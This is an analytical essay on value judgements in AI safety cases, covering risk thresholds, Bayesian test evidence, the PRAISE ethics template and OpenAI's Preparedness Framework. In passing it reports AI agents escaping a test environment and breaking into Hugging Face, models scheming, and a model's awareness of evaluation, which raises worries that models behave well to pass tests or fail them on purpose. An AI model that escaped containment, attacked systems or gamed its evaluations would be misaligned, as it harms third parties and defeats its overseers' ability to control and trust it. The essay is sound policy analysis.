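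In the same way, an AI evaluator can report one probability, and a company can require stronger evidence for a public release than for giving the model to 50 vetted researchers.

In his reply, Jeffrey moves the judgement of whether the evidence is sufficient from the scientist to the person making the decision. This is closer to separating their responsibilities than to separating value judgements from evidence in reasoning. He concedes more than he might seem to, because he doesn't claim that the second kind of separation is possible.

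He also admits that his view has great difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines the probability of a hypothesis, and it does not resemble science as people usually practise it. Physics textbooks, for example, present Maxwell's equations as laws, without assigning them probabilities.

### A model with 3,000 clean tests

To see what the reply achieves, suppose a model is acceptable only if it fails dangerously in at most 1 in 1,000 uses. Evaluators run 3,000 independent tests, representative of real use, and see no dangerous failures.

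To calculate the probability that the model is over the limit, the evaluators need a prior, which expresses how likely they considered each possible failure rate before testing. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. As in the cyberattack example, the probability of n clean tests in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ, where r is now the true rate of dangerous failures. With a uniform prior, the probability that r is above a limit L is the area under this curve to the right of L, divided by the whole area under it:

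P = (1 − L)ⁿ⁺¹

With L = 0.001 and n = 3,000, P is 0.999³⁰⁰¹ = 0.0497, or about 5.0%.

Now someone has to decide whether a 5.0% chance of being over the limit is too high. Let H be the cost of wrongful release, which means releasing a model that is over the limit. Let D be the cost of wrongful delay, which means holding back a model that is within it. Releasing the model has an expected cost of P × H, and delaying it has an expected cost of (1 − P) × D. Releasing is better if

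P × H < (1 − P) × D

Rearranging this gives P < D / (D + H), so the highest acceptable probability of being over the limit is

p* = D / (D + H)

Jeffrey reasons the same way about a skater who thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, then D = H and p* is 50%. The skater puts the chance of the ice breaking at only 20%, so he should skate.

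If wrongful release of the model is 19 times as bad as wrongful delay, p* is 1/20, or 5%. The model narrowly passes, because the evaluators needed 2,994 clean tests and ran 3,000. If wrongful release is 99 times as bad, p* is 1% and the model fails on the same evidence. The evaluators would need 4,602 clean tests, about 1,600 more than they ran.

The limit is 1 in 1,000 in both cases, so a legislature that chose only the limit would leave an important value judgement to somebody else. That person doesn't have to be the evaluator, who can report 5.0% without knowing anything about D or H. Jeffrey's reply solves this part of the problem.

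The rule simplifies by treating every model over the limit as equally bad. On these assumptions, a model that passed 3,000 tests but is over the limit would have an expected failure rate of about 1.33 in 1,000, only a third above the limit. Someone who set H by imagining a model that fails constantly would demand too much evidence. A better reason for caution is that the assumptions behind the 5.0% might be wrong.

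### The prior and the choice of tests

Rudner had already considered the proposal to report probabilities, and he thought it did not solve the problem, because a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has probability p has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is p. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

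The objection is unconvincing for the arithmetic, because calculating 0.999³⁰⁰¹ requires no value judgements. It is much stronger for the assumptions that go into the calculation. The table shows how the result changes when evaluators make different assumptions. The second row is the original case, and each of the other rows changes one thing about it.

| Assumption | Probability of being over the limit | Wrongful release 19 times as bad | Wrongful release 99 times as bad |
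|---|---|---|---|
| There was a 50% chance before testing that the model could never fail, and otherwise the prior is uniform | 0.002% | Pass | Pass |
| The prior is uniform | 5.0% | Pass | Fail |
| The previous model's one failure in 1,000 tests also counts as evidence about this one | 9.1% | Fail | Fail |
| One of the 3,000 answers was borderline and counts as a failure | 19.9% | Fail | Fail |
| Real use causes failures three times as often as the tests do | 37% | Fail | Fail |

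None of these assumptions is absurd. An engineer might think a new filter blocks every dangerous answer, which would support the first row. A sceptic might point out that the new model is a slightly modified version of the old one, so the old model's failure is relevant. Attackers also try harder than most testers, so the last row could easily be too optimistic.

Evaluators can settle some of this with more evidence. For instance, they could compare their test prompts with what real users type, or check how well priors based on earlier models predicted later failures. But when the evidence doesn't settle a question, they still have to choose, and Rudner's argument applies to that choice. An evaluator who would rather overestimate the danger than underestimate it has a reason to count the borderline answer as a failure.

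She could also report the whole table and let the decision-maker choose a row. This is a good idea when there are five rows. But ten assumptions with two reasonable options each would produce 1,024 combinations, and she would have to decide which ones deserved the decision-maker's attention. The decision-maker would probably know less than she does about which combinations are plausible.

### Hedged claims

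The philosopher Gregor Betz (2013) defends a broader version of Jeffrey's proposal. He argues that scientists need not give a precise probability, because they can weaken or qualify a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it. They might give a range instead of a single figure, or state the assumptions a finding depends on. His main example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments and asks its authors to make less precise statements when the evidence is weaker.

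In the example with 3,000 tests, the evaluators could avoid choosing a prior by writing, "If the tests are independent and representative, a model that fails once in 1,000 uses would have had only a 5% chance of passing all of them." This is true whatever anyone believed beforehand, but it doesn't give the probability that the model is over the limit, which the decision-maker needs to compare with p*. To get that probability she has to choose a prior herself, so the evaluators' hedging makes their statement safer but leaves more of the work to her.

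*The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that the IPCC still has to "translate" claims for policymakers. Policymakers can do little with a finding so heavily qualified that they don't understand its implications, and whoever simplifies it has to decide which qualifications are safe to leave out.

Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion by considering the format in which advisers must report. Rudner assumed that scientists have to accept or reject a hypothesis, but other required formats can raise the same problem. Suppose a regulator's form offers only "low", "medium" and "high", and an evaluator thinks a model's risk is 70% likely to be low and 30% likely to be high. No option matches her opinion, because "low" leaves out a substantial danger, "high" is probably false, and "medium"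 describes a possibility she doesn't believe in. To choose one, she has to consider what the regulator will do with her answer.

Steele also tries to complete Rudner's reply to the proposal that scientists report probabilities. She distinguishes private from public decisions. Publishing "95%" for a regulator to act on is a choice, which a person can make carefully or carelessly, even if she doesn't choose to be 95% confident any more than she chooses her other beliefs. This argument seems better than the claim that believing a probability means accepting another hypothesis, but it shows only that advisers are responsible for what they publish. An evaluator could take that responsibility seriously and still decide that the best policy is to report exactly what she believes.

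Speakers at the 2026 AAP philosophy conference in Australia raised the different problem that scientists also help decide which actions and outcomes policymakers consider. In the 3,000-test example, the only options were to release the model or delay it. An evaluator who mentioned a limited release to vetted users could change the decision without changing any probability.

*Making Uncertainties Explicit* takes a reasonable middle position, arguing that scientists can achieve Jeffrey's ideal where their choice of method adds little uncertainty and people are unlikely to manipulate or misunderstand the results. Counting defects in a large random sample of ball bearings would probably meet both conditions, but testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities often would not, because the results depend heavily on how evaluators test it and a developer has an incentive to quote the 5.0% and omit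 the assumptions.

### Whether a safety claim is a claim of knowledge

Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, defend a clearer separation between value judgements and facts. They argue that the claim that a system is acceptably safe is descriptive when a safety case supports it. The value judgements are made earlier, when someone sets the safety requirements and decides what counts as safe enough. Whether the system meets those requirements is then a matter of fact.

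Kaas and Habli illustrate this with an elevator. One person might call it safe enough because its cables are 100 times as strong as the heaviest load requires. Another might say they must be 1,000 times as strong. The second person is disputing the requirement rather than the first person's claim about the cables. Kaas and Habli also discuss an AI system that predicts when hospital patients are ready to come off a ventilator. There, the facts comparable to cable strength include how often the system wrongly predicts that a patient is ready.

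Their argument works best when an authority has set the requirement. The EU's Code of Practice and California's law leave developers to define their own thresholds for AI, so a developer's statement that its model is "acceptably safe" may depend on a value judgement that nobody else has made or endorsed. The word "safe" can also hide that judgement. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, describe intelligence as a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Safety is plausibly another. Many people who hear that a model is safe will take this to mean that it is all right to use, not just that it met a requirement in a document they haven't read.

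Kaas and Habli also say that a well-supported safety claim is knowledge, though it could turn out to be mistaken. In their view, someone knows that a system is safe only if the claim is true, they are justified in believing it, and their belief comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. Reading and understanding safety test results might be such a process.

The model with 3,000 clean tests is a difficult case for this theory. Suppose its true failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Its developers believe that it is, and on their assumptions there was a 95% chance that this belief would be true. Whether they know it depends on whether 95% is reliable enough, and the theory doesn't specify a figure. If the required reliability rises with the stakes, the developers might know that the model is within the limit when wrongful release is 19 times as bad as wrongful delay, but not when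 it is 99 times as bad. Some philosophers accept that knowledge depends on the stakes in this way, but they can't then appeal to knowledge to keep the stakes out of the evidence.

Two of their arguments are also in tension. They say that infallible knowledge of an AI system's safety is impossible because its behaviour is uncertain, its inner workings are opaque, and people use it in many different settings. These are good reasons, but they also make it hard to establish that a testing method is reliable. Engineers can compare decades of predictions about steel cables with what happened to the cables, but developers have no comparable record for predictions about catastrophes that a new kind of model might cause.

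Kaas and Habli concede in a footnote that values affect which evidence people gather and how they interpret it, and that two people may disagree about whether the same evidence is sufficient. They maintain that the factual and evaluative parts are still conceptually separate. That seems right, but it is compatible with Rudner's argument that deciding to accept a factual claim, such as "the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000", requires a value judgement.

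### A biology trial

Real evidence about AI is usually much less tidy than 3,000 independent tests. In a 2026 trial, Hong and colleagues studied whether AI models help people with little laboratory experience do biological work similar to the steps for producing a virus. They randomly assigned 153 people to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

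On that measure, there is no sign that AI helped. But hardly anyone finished in either group, so the comparison would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The dioxin study had a similar limitation, since 50 rats per dose were too few to reveal a small increase in cancer. Combining results from the individual tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made people somewhat less successful or more than doubled their chance of success.

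A developer could truthfully report either that the trial found no significant benefit from AI or that AI probably helped. Which statement belongs at the top of a safety case depends partly on which misunderstanding would be worse.

Suppose a developer's red line is a doubling of success on a typical task. If the interval covers 95% of the probability and the estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13% chance that the models are over the line. By the rule above, the developer should treat them as over the line if wrongful release is more than about seven times as bad as wrongful delay. Someone who thought it was only three times as bad could release them based on the same trial.

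The participants used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Anyone who cites the trial in a safety case for a newer model has to decide how much to raise the estimate, which can't be determined from the trial's results.

### Precautionary classifications

When evidence is inconclusive, developers sometimes act as if a model were dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, which require increasingly strong safeguards. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the model's system card. In August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had reached Critical, Reuters reported.

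These decisions fit Jeffrey's view quite well. He quotes the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who held that people really decide to take a definite action rather than to accept a hypothesis. OpenAI could apply the safeguards for a model with critical capabilities without accepting that Astra had such capabilities. It also told readers that the evidence was inconclusive, which a bare classification of "Critical" would have hidden.

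But "cannot rule out" is not a probability. If OpenAI thought there was a 10% chance that Astra was over the Critical threshold, treating it as Critical made sense if missing a Critical model would be more than nine times as bad as taking unnecessary precautions. If the chance was 1%, it had to be more than 99 times as bad. Readers who don't know the probability can't tell how cautious OpenAI was being, or whether it would do the same for the next model. Testing can't completely rule out a dangerous ability, so there must be some probability low enough for OpenAI to ignore.

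The burden of unnecessary precautions is easier to see. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that after determining on 7 August that Astra might have critical capabilities, OpenAI extended its strictest monitoring to all tool-using applications of the model. This monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers. Many of Astra's workloads stayed paused while OpenAI upgraded the systems they ran on, and the company said the higher security standards had caused significant costs and delays. The classification was not the only reason for these measures, some of which also followed from the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the model Critical, which suggests that the precautions were not wasted.

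Jeffrey discusses minimax, the extremely cautious rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. He thought it would be a good rule for some decisions but a poor one to use for all of them, and that nobody had explained which decisions it suited. A developer that treated a model as Critical whenever it could imagine a disaster would nearly be following this rule and would never release anything, while one that waited for proof of danger would not be cautious enough.

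The choice of default also affects how thoroughly developers test their models. A developer benefits from weak tests if its model counts as safe until someone shows that it is dangerous. If the model instead counts as dangerous until the developer can rule this out, weak tests work against the developer, because it has to keep paying for safeguards that better evidence might show to be unnecessary.

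## The view that the case should defend its own threshold

A developer that can't tell whether its model is dangerous makes a value judgement whichever way it classifies the model. Several researchers at the University of York want developers to defend such judgements in the safety case, along with the level of risk they treat as acceptable. A developer would have to explain who bears the risk, what those people get in return, and why they should accept the risk.

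### Acceptable to whom

Habli, a member of the York group, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Under this definition, a developer has to defend the value claim as well as the factual one. Habli thinks acceptability depends on who would bear the risk and what else is at stake for them. He wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to take part in the decision, fully informed of the benefits and risks.

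The best argument for this view is that developers already mostly decide what risk is acceptable for frontier AI, and if they report only a number, reviewers can't examine the reasons for it.

Even a good public limit can miss things that matter in a particular case, such as the British landlords who skipped gas checks. Safety measures can also harm people, and Habli wants developers to avoid those that unjustly restrict personal freedom or worsen existing inequalities. But a developer who had to report only the total risk could present any such measure as an improvement.

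*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) builds these ideas into a general method. BIG stands for Balanced, Integrated and Grounded, and the method covers the whole system rather than just the AI model. For a diagnostic tool, that would include the scanner, the doctors' ability to notice biased results, and whether the hospital is using the tool to make up for a staff shortage. The University of York's guide to the method, *The BIG Argument*, presents it as suitable for frontier models too. Habli wants balance because he thinks it is difficult and counterproductive to consider safety in isolation from fairness.

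### How an ethics assurance argument works

Two members of the BIG team, Habli and John McDermid, had already helped to work out how a developer could argue that a system is acceptable. *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2023) provides a GSN template called PRAISE. Its top claim is that using the system in a particular setting will be ethically acceptable, which the paper defines as meaning that the people affected "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it".

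The supporting argument uses four principles, which Porter and colleagues adapted from medical ethics:

- **Beneficence:** The system should benefit the people it affects.
- **Non-maleficence:** It should not cause them unjustified harm.
- **Respect for human autonomy:** They should be able to live and act according to their own reasons.
- **Justice:** The benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy should be shared equitably among them.

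A fifth principle, transparency, supports the others by requiring enough information for people to check the argument.

Porter and colleagues illustrate the template with an imaginary robo-taxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to places within a five-mile-wide area. The six affected groups are passengers, other people in the area (including pedestrians and human taxi drivers), workers who build or run the service, the manufacturer, the operator and the city council. Whoever writes the case fills in one table of benefits to each group, one of risks and one of limits on autonomy. For each risk, they have to establish the kind of harm, its likelihood and its severity. Estimating the likelihood requires empirical evidence, and the developer has to keep monitoring the risk after launch.

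The author then uses the three tables to argue that the distribution is just, which involves removing combinations of roles that are obviously unfair. No group should bear risk without benefit, and a group that gets only a small benefit should receive compensation. For example, a service that put human taxi drivers out of work and gave them nothing would fail. Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that nobody should deploy a system if these combinations can't be removed.

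The author also has to check that the service wouldn't entrench inequalities. A robo-taxi might be convenient for most passengers but inaccessible to disabled people, or it might mean that poorer residents have to go further for affordable transport.

Finally, the developer's team and the affected groups try to agree on what remains through "reflective equilibrium", a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. They compare their intuitions about the case with ethical principles and practical facts about technology, money and law. They propose changes until every group can endorse the result without an unpalatable compromise. Residents might agree to the service provided that the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders if the air gets worse. The developer updates the tables of who gains and who loses as it makes changes, so a reviewer can see what each group gave up.

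This approach partly separates facts from values. A reviewer who rejects the final distribution can still use the likelihoods in the risk table. But the template doesn't set a numerical limit, and Porter and colleagues leave open whether risks such as psychological harm and loss of privacy should have thresholds. They also put their definition of "ethically acceptable" in a context box. They defend the four principles in a separate confidence argument, but a developer who follows the template mainly argues that its system meets their standard, not that the standard is right.

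### Two safety cases for one robo-taxi

A simpler criterion for automated driving is that the cars should be safer than human drivers on average. This is easy to understand, and a car that meets it will save lives if it replaces the same amount of human driving. But it is difficult to check early on. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that its cars have a lower rate, a developer would need them to drive about 300 million miles without a death. A hundred cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take 60 years to cover that distance, and the developer would probably have replaced the software many times by then.

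Less serious crashes provide evidence much sooner. If human drivers cause one serious injury per million miles, the developer could show that the same fleet was safer on that measure after about seven months without a serious injury. But a car that avoids most minor collisions might still make a rare mistake that kills someone, so the developer would have to argue that injury rates are a good guide to death rates.

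The average human is also a questionable standard of comparison. Khlaaf and Myers West object to it because AI systems fail differently from people. Habli makes a related complaint about medicine, where studies treat doctors' past performance as the main benchmark for clinical AI even though it may not suit new or unforeseen situations.

Even perfect data on the average would not show who is harmed. The table gives invented figures for the deaths expected each year from the same set of journeys in a large city. In the second robo-taxi design, the cars drive much more slowly near schools, which protects children, but some passengers get impatient and go back to taxis with human drivers.

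| People killed | Human drivers | Robo-taxis, first design | Robo-taxis, slower near schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Adult pedestrians | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Child pedestrians | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 8 |

A developer who only had to beat the human average could submit the first design and truthfully report that it reduces deaths by 30%, without telling readers that three times as many children would die.

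Under PRAISE, the developer would have to list children as a separate group and explain why they should face more danger so that passengers can have cheaper and safer journeys. Cleaner air would be a small benefit compared with a tripled risk of death, and it is hard to think of adequate compensation. The children's parents could reasonably reject the first design, but they would have much less reason to reject the second, because it leaves no group in the table at greater risk than it was with human drivers.

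However, the second design kills one more person a year. Someone who only cares about saving as many lives as possible would choose the first. Someone who prefers the second could reply that passengers choose to ride, while children don't choose to be run over. HSE set different limits for workers and the public for the same reason. PRAISE has no formula for deciding how many extra deaths a fairer distribution is worth. Its advantage is that the developer would have to report both designs' effects on each group and defend its choice.

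A regulator could get part of this advantage by setting a public limit, such as requiring that no group face a higher risk than it does from human drivers. The developer would then need to report risks by group but not write an ethical argument. This works if the regulator can tell in advance which groups to protect. An argument specific to the system is more useful when a problem is unexpected, for example if the cars turn out to be worse at recognising people in wheelchairs.

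### What frontier safety cases lack

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan compare work on safety cases for frontier AI with established practice in safety engineering. They think the work on frontier AI has been valuable but has left out much of what makes safety cases useful in other industries.

The main objection is that frontier safety cases concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in testing. Feakins and colleagues similarly want a developer to explain how it chose its training data and methods, and to keep updating the case until it withdraws the model. They acknowledge that some frontier AI researchers mention these steps, but find their accounts short on detail.

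They also object to how these cases define the harms that matter. *Safety Cases* limits its analysis to catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A model that flatters its users could harm many people psychologically without reaching that threshold. Feakins and colleagues ask when a known fault, such as a model pursuing the wrong goal, becomes serious enough to count, and who decides. These are questions about acceptable risk, but a developer can answer them implicitly when it sets the scope of the case.

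Established practice also requires developers to document what they did about each remaining risk, and a "risk owner" to decide whether to accept it or reduce it further. Feakins and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, which reduced measured scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the developer doesn't share) from over 10% to under 1%. This reduction doesn't establish that the remaining rate is acceptable, which depends on what the model could do in those cases and to whom.

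Feakins and colleagues sketch their own case, whose top claim is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". They consider the danger that the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the danger that it only pretends to share its developers' goals. For each, they cite controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. They say the purpose is to show that the developer has controlled the dangers as thoroughly as possible.

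The sketch covers the factual side in much more detail than acceptability. Read literally, the top claim requires the probability of catastrophe to be zero, which no evidence could establish. Feakins and colleagues explain the sketch without giving an acceptable level of remaining risk or discussing how to share that risk fairly. Elsewhere they write that regulators, users and developers need to decide how much risk to tolerate, but in their example of reducing the weapons risk, the risk owner may accept that one of the training methods makes the model more sycophantic. The example gives users no say in this, although they would be the ones dealing with the sycophancy. It therefore falls short of a proposal by Habli, who co-wrote the paper, that affected people should take part in such decisions.

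They suggest the ALARP principle for catastrophes so severe that even a negligible probability would dominate the risk assessment. But if the harm were infinite, any reduction in its probability would have infinite expected value. No safety measure that reduced it could then cost grossly more than it was worth, so the developer could never stop adding measures. ALARP helps only after someone has decided to treat the harm as finite, and the developer would need to defend that decision too.

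Applying PRAISE to a frontier model would address acceptability directly, but it might be too strict. Billions of people who never use the model would bear some risk of a disaster, so the developer would need to show that these people benefit. It could point to future medical discoveries, but Porter and colleagues approvingly quote Hansson's statement that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". If the developer can't count merely probable benefits, it could hardly ever justify imposing a small risk on everyone. A more sensible reading is that the evidence for the benefits should be about as good as the evidence for the risks.

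### Justifying whatever the developer can meet

The main objection to this view is that developers would defend whatever threshold they could meet, which is the motivated reasoning that a limit fixed in advance is supposed to prevent. Ethical arguments might make such reasoning easier than numerical limits do. A reviewer can see immediately that a risk of 3 × 10⁻⁷ is above a limit of 10⁻⁷, but it's harder for her to tell whether cleaner air is a fair exchange for a more dangerous street.

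Feakins and colleagues discuss a broader worry from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Someone whose job is to argue convincingly for a conclusion may stop looking for reasons to doubt it. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, and that one which merely confirms a decision is what engineers call "paper safety". This is a good defence of proper safety cases, but a company with a launch date to meet may not produce one.

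*Safety Cases* suggests turning successful arguments into hard standards, which would give developers less freedom to choose convenient arguments. Feakins and colleagues reject this idea because they think safety cases should be flexible and specific to their context. But this flexibility allows a developer to adjust its threshold to fit its results, so supporters of the York approach need some other way to prevent that.

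Independent review is the most familiar one. Assurance cases in defence, aviation and healthcare often inform a third party's decision to approve a system. A reviewer who saw many cases could notice if a developer gave faster medical research one value when justifying a risk and another when rejecting a costly safeguard. But she would need the power to refuse approval and an income that didn't depend on the developer. She would also need a standard for judging ethical arguments, or she could only check that they were consistent.

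Involving the people affected makes it harder for a developer to leave out inconvenient facts. Those people may also think of problems that engineers don't. Porter and colleagues imagine a passenger riding alone at night who wouldn't want the robo-taxi to pick up a drunken stag party. But if the developer chooses the participants, it can choose agreeable ones. It might also dismiss an objection as unreasonable, since under PRAISE only reasonable objections count. If every group instead has an effective veto, the taxi drivers could block a service that would save lives, leaving the city with human drivers, who are more dangerous.

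Participation is also much harder to arrange for a frontier model than for taxis in one part of a city, because a model available worldwide could affect almost anyone and its developers often avoid specifying what it is for. Porter and colleagues accept that regulators may sometimes have to consent on people's behalf. For a risk to the whole world, that would probably be the normal arrangement. Public authorities would then be making the decision again, but they would have the developer's ethical argument to consider.

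A third party could also argue that the system is dangerous. According to Feakins and colleagues, *Safety Cases* proposes that evaluators review such arguments, called "risk cases", alongside the developer's safety case, and the International AI Safety Report has cited the idea. The third party would rarely lack objections, because *Safety Cases* rates sixteen kinds of safety argument on how practical they are, how much confidence they could provide and whether they would work for very powerful systems, and none gets full marks on all three. The third party could also attack the threshold, for example by pointing out that it ignores the combined risk from many similar models.

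Feakins and colleagues are sceptical. They report that the UK Ministry of Defence and other authorities reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and that risk cases were originally designed to replace safety cases, not accompany them. If the ministry was considering a replacement, its decision is only weak evidence against using both. Using both would at least give someone a professional reason to criticise the developer's threshold. But the two sides might agree on all the facts and disagree only about how much risk is tolerable, and the reviewer would then have to make that value judgement.

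### A trial on a medical voice agent

There is little evidence about how well ethics assurance works in practice. The robo-taxi service is imaginary, but *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and Lim, 2023) reports interim findings from applying the template to Dora, a real AI voice agent that provides telemedicine. The process identified some of Dora's positive ethical effects and led to unexpected findings.

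This suggests that people can use the template on a real service and learn from it, but it is weaker evidence that the template produces fair decisions. Three of the template's four authors worked on the study. A stricter test would be whether outside reviewers could use the template to persuade a reluctant developer to change or withdraw a system. Dora also has a fairly specific purpose and identifiable patients and clinicians, so the people affected are much easier to find than they would be for a frontier model. The University of York suggests that PRAISE could become a "gold standard" for ethics assurance, but that would require trials on systems whose developers had more to lose from an unfavourable result.

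## The view that capability thresholds and judgement should replace stated risk levels

Frontier AI companies test what a model can do, add safeguards when it crosses a capability threshold, and have senior staff judge whether the safeguards are good enough. They mostly don't state the risks they accept as probabilities or write ethical arguments for accepting them. OpenAI wants the law to take a similar approach, and in September 2026 it said it would work with Congress on mandatory national regulation that is "capability-based".

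### The case for current practice

People who defend this practice distrust risk estimates. To compare a model with a limit of 10⁻⁷, a developer has to estimate how many people want to cause a disaster, how many of them would use this model, and how often they would succeed, with few past cases to learn from. Koessler and colleagues favour risk thresholds in principle, but they call current estimates of AI risk "highly unreliable" and don't think companies can base decisions on them yet. A developer that relied on them might release a dangerous model because several guesses multiplied together gave a small number.

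Koessler and colleagues consider capabilities a better proxy for risk than training computation, and easier to evaluate than risk itself. For example, to find out whether a model can exploit unknown software flaws, evaluators can give it software that contains such flaws and count how many it exploits. Other people can repeat the test.

The field also changes so quickly that fixed commitments go out of date. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as the dangerous capabilities the company tracked. It listed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards separately, as research topics for which OpenAI was still developing tests. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*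 (2026) reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules because they were outdated.

This is a good reason to revise capability thresholds and safeguards often, but a weak reason not to state a risk level. A limit of 10⁻⁷ a year for an event that kills 1,000 people means the same thing whatever models can do, while a capability threshold based on one step in a laboratory procedure might be irrelevant within a year. Koessler and colleagues count this as an advantage of risk thresholds, because such thresholds avoid locking in safety measures too early. A company with a risk limit can replace an outdated safeguard and keep the same standard.

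Tests are also less dependable than they used to be. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access while it built new tests. The AI publication Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated, which raises the concern that it behaves well in order to pass. This mainly affects tests of behaviour, but a model that recognised a capability test could also fail it on purpose.

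Even a reliable capability test doesn't determine whether a company should release a model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release Astra even though it met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI could do this because its rules call for stronger safeguards at that level but don't forbid a launch, so someone still has to judge whether the safeguards are strong enough.

### Deriving capability thresholds from a risk limit

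Koessler and colleagues recommend an intermediate position, in which a company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model of how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, and uses it to identify the abilities at which the risk would exceed the limit and the safeguards that would bring it back down. Those abilities become the capability thresholds, which the company mainly relies on to make decisions.

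Suppose a company decides that a model may add at most 10⁻⁵ to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Its experts think that 20 groups a year would seek the model's help with such an attack, and that a model able to guide a beginner through every step would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 20,000. Without safeguards, the model would add about 20 × 1/20,000, or 10⁻³, which is 100 times the limit. The company therefore sets a capability threshold at "can guide a beginner through every step" and requires any model that reaches it to have safeguards that stop 99% of the groups.

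*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends pairs like this. The first half is a "key risk indicator", a measurable proxy for the level of risk, and the second is a "key control indicator", a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work. If a model reaches the first and the company can't achieve the second, the company should pause. On launch day, staff need to measure only what the model can do and how often the safeguards fail, and don't have to estimate the probability of an attack.

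The 99% figure still depends on the unreliable estimate. If 200 groups would seek help instead of 20, the added probability could reach 10⁻⁴ with the same safeguards, and the company would need safeguards that stop 99.9%. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them. They would also let companies use risk estimates directly as one of several considerations in launch decisions, and give the estimates more weight if they improve.

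Stating an acceptable level of risk seems better than using capability thresholds alone. A company with no view about acceptable risk has no reason to require safeguards that stop 99% of attackers rather than 90%. Its experts could choose 99% by intuition, but they would probably be relying on rough estimates of how many attackers there are and how much harm is tolerable. If they write down an estimate of 20 attacker groups, an intelligence agency that knows of 200 can correct them.

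### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind word the decision

OpenAI's framework defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes. Before deployment, a model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

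Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the factual findings go into two reports, one on whether the model has crossed a threshold and the other on how well its safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, reviews both reports, assesses the residual risk and advises whether the model is safe enough. The company's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

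Leadership therefore decides what risk to accept, but the advice it receives already mixes facts with value judgements. If the advisers report only that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a leader who disagrees can't tell whether she is disputing the measurements or the standard. The leaders could decide whether the risk was tolerable if the advisers instead reported, for example, that 1 in 100 attempts to get around the safeguards succeeded.

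Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, notes that the board committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and that the company must consider only its mission in safety decisions. The second rule keeps profit out of those decisions, at least on paper, but doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and someone who expected enormous benefits could conclude that the mission favoured a risky launch.

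The people who assess the facts may also have become less independent. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI moved work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems. The assessors will probably understand the models better there, and colleagues can leave warnings with a separate team and forget them. But the assessors now work beside people who want to launch. A limit set by someone else would give them some protection, because their colleagues could press them to lower the risk estimate but not to relax the limit.

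Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks includes a condition of harm "at severe scale", so the capability finding depends on a value judgement. Evaluators can measure how much the model helps, but they can't say whether it has crossed the threshold until someone decides how much harm is severe. If the threshold were defined by specific tasks, they could report the capability first and leave the decision about severity to others.

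### Adjusting to competitors

OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

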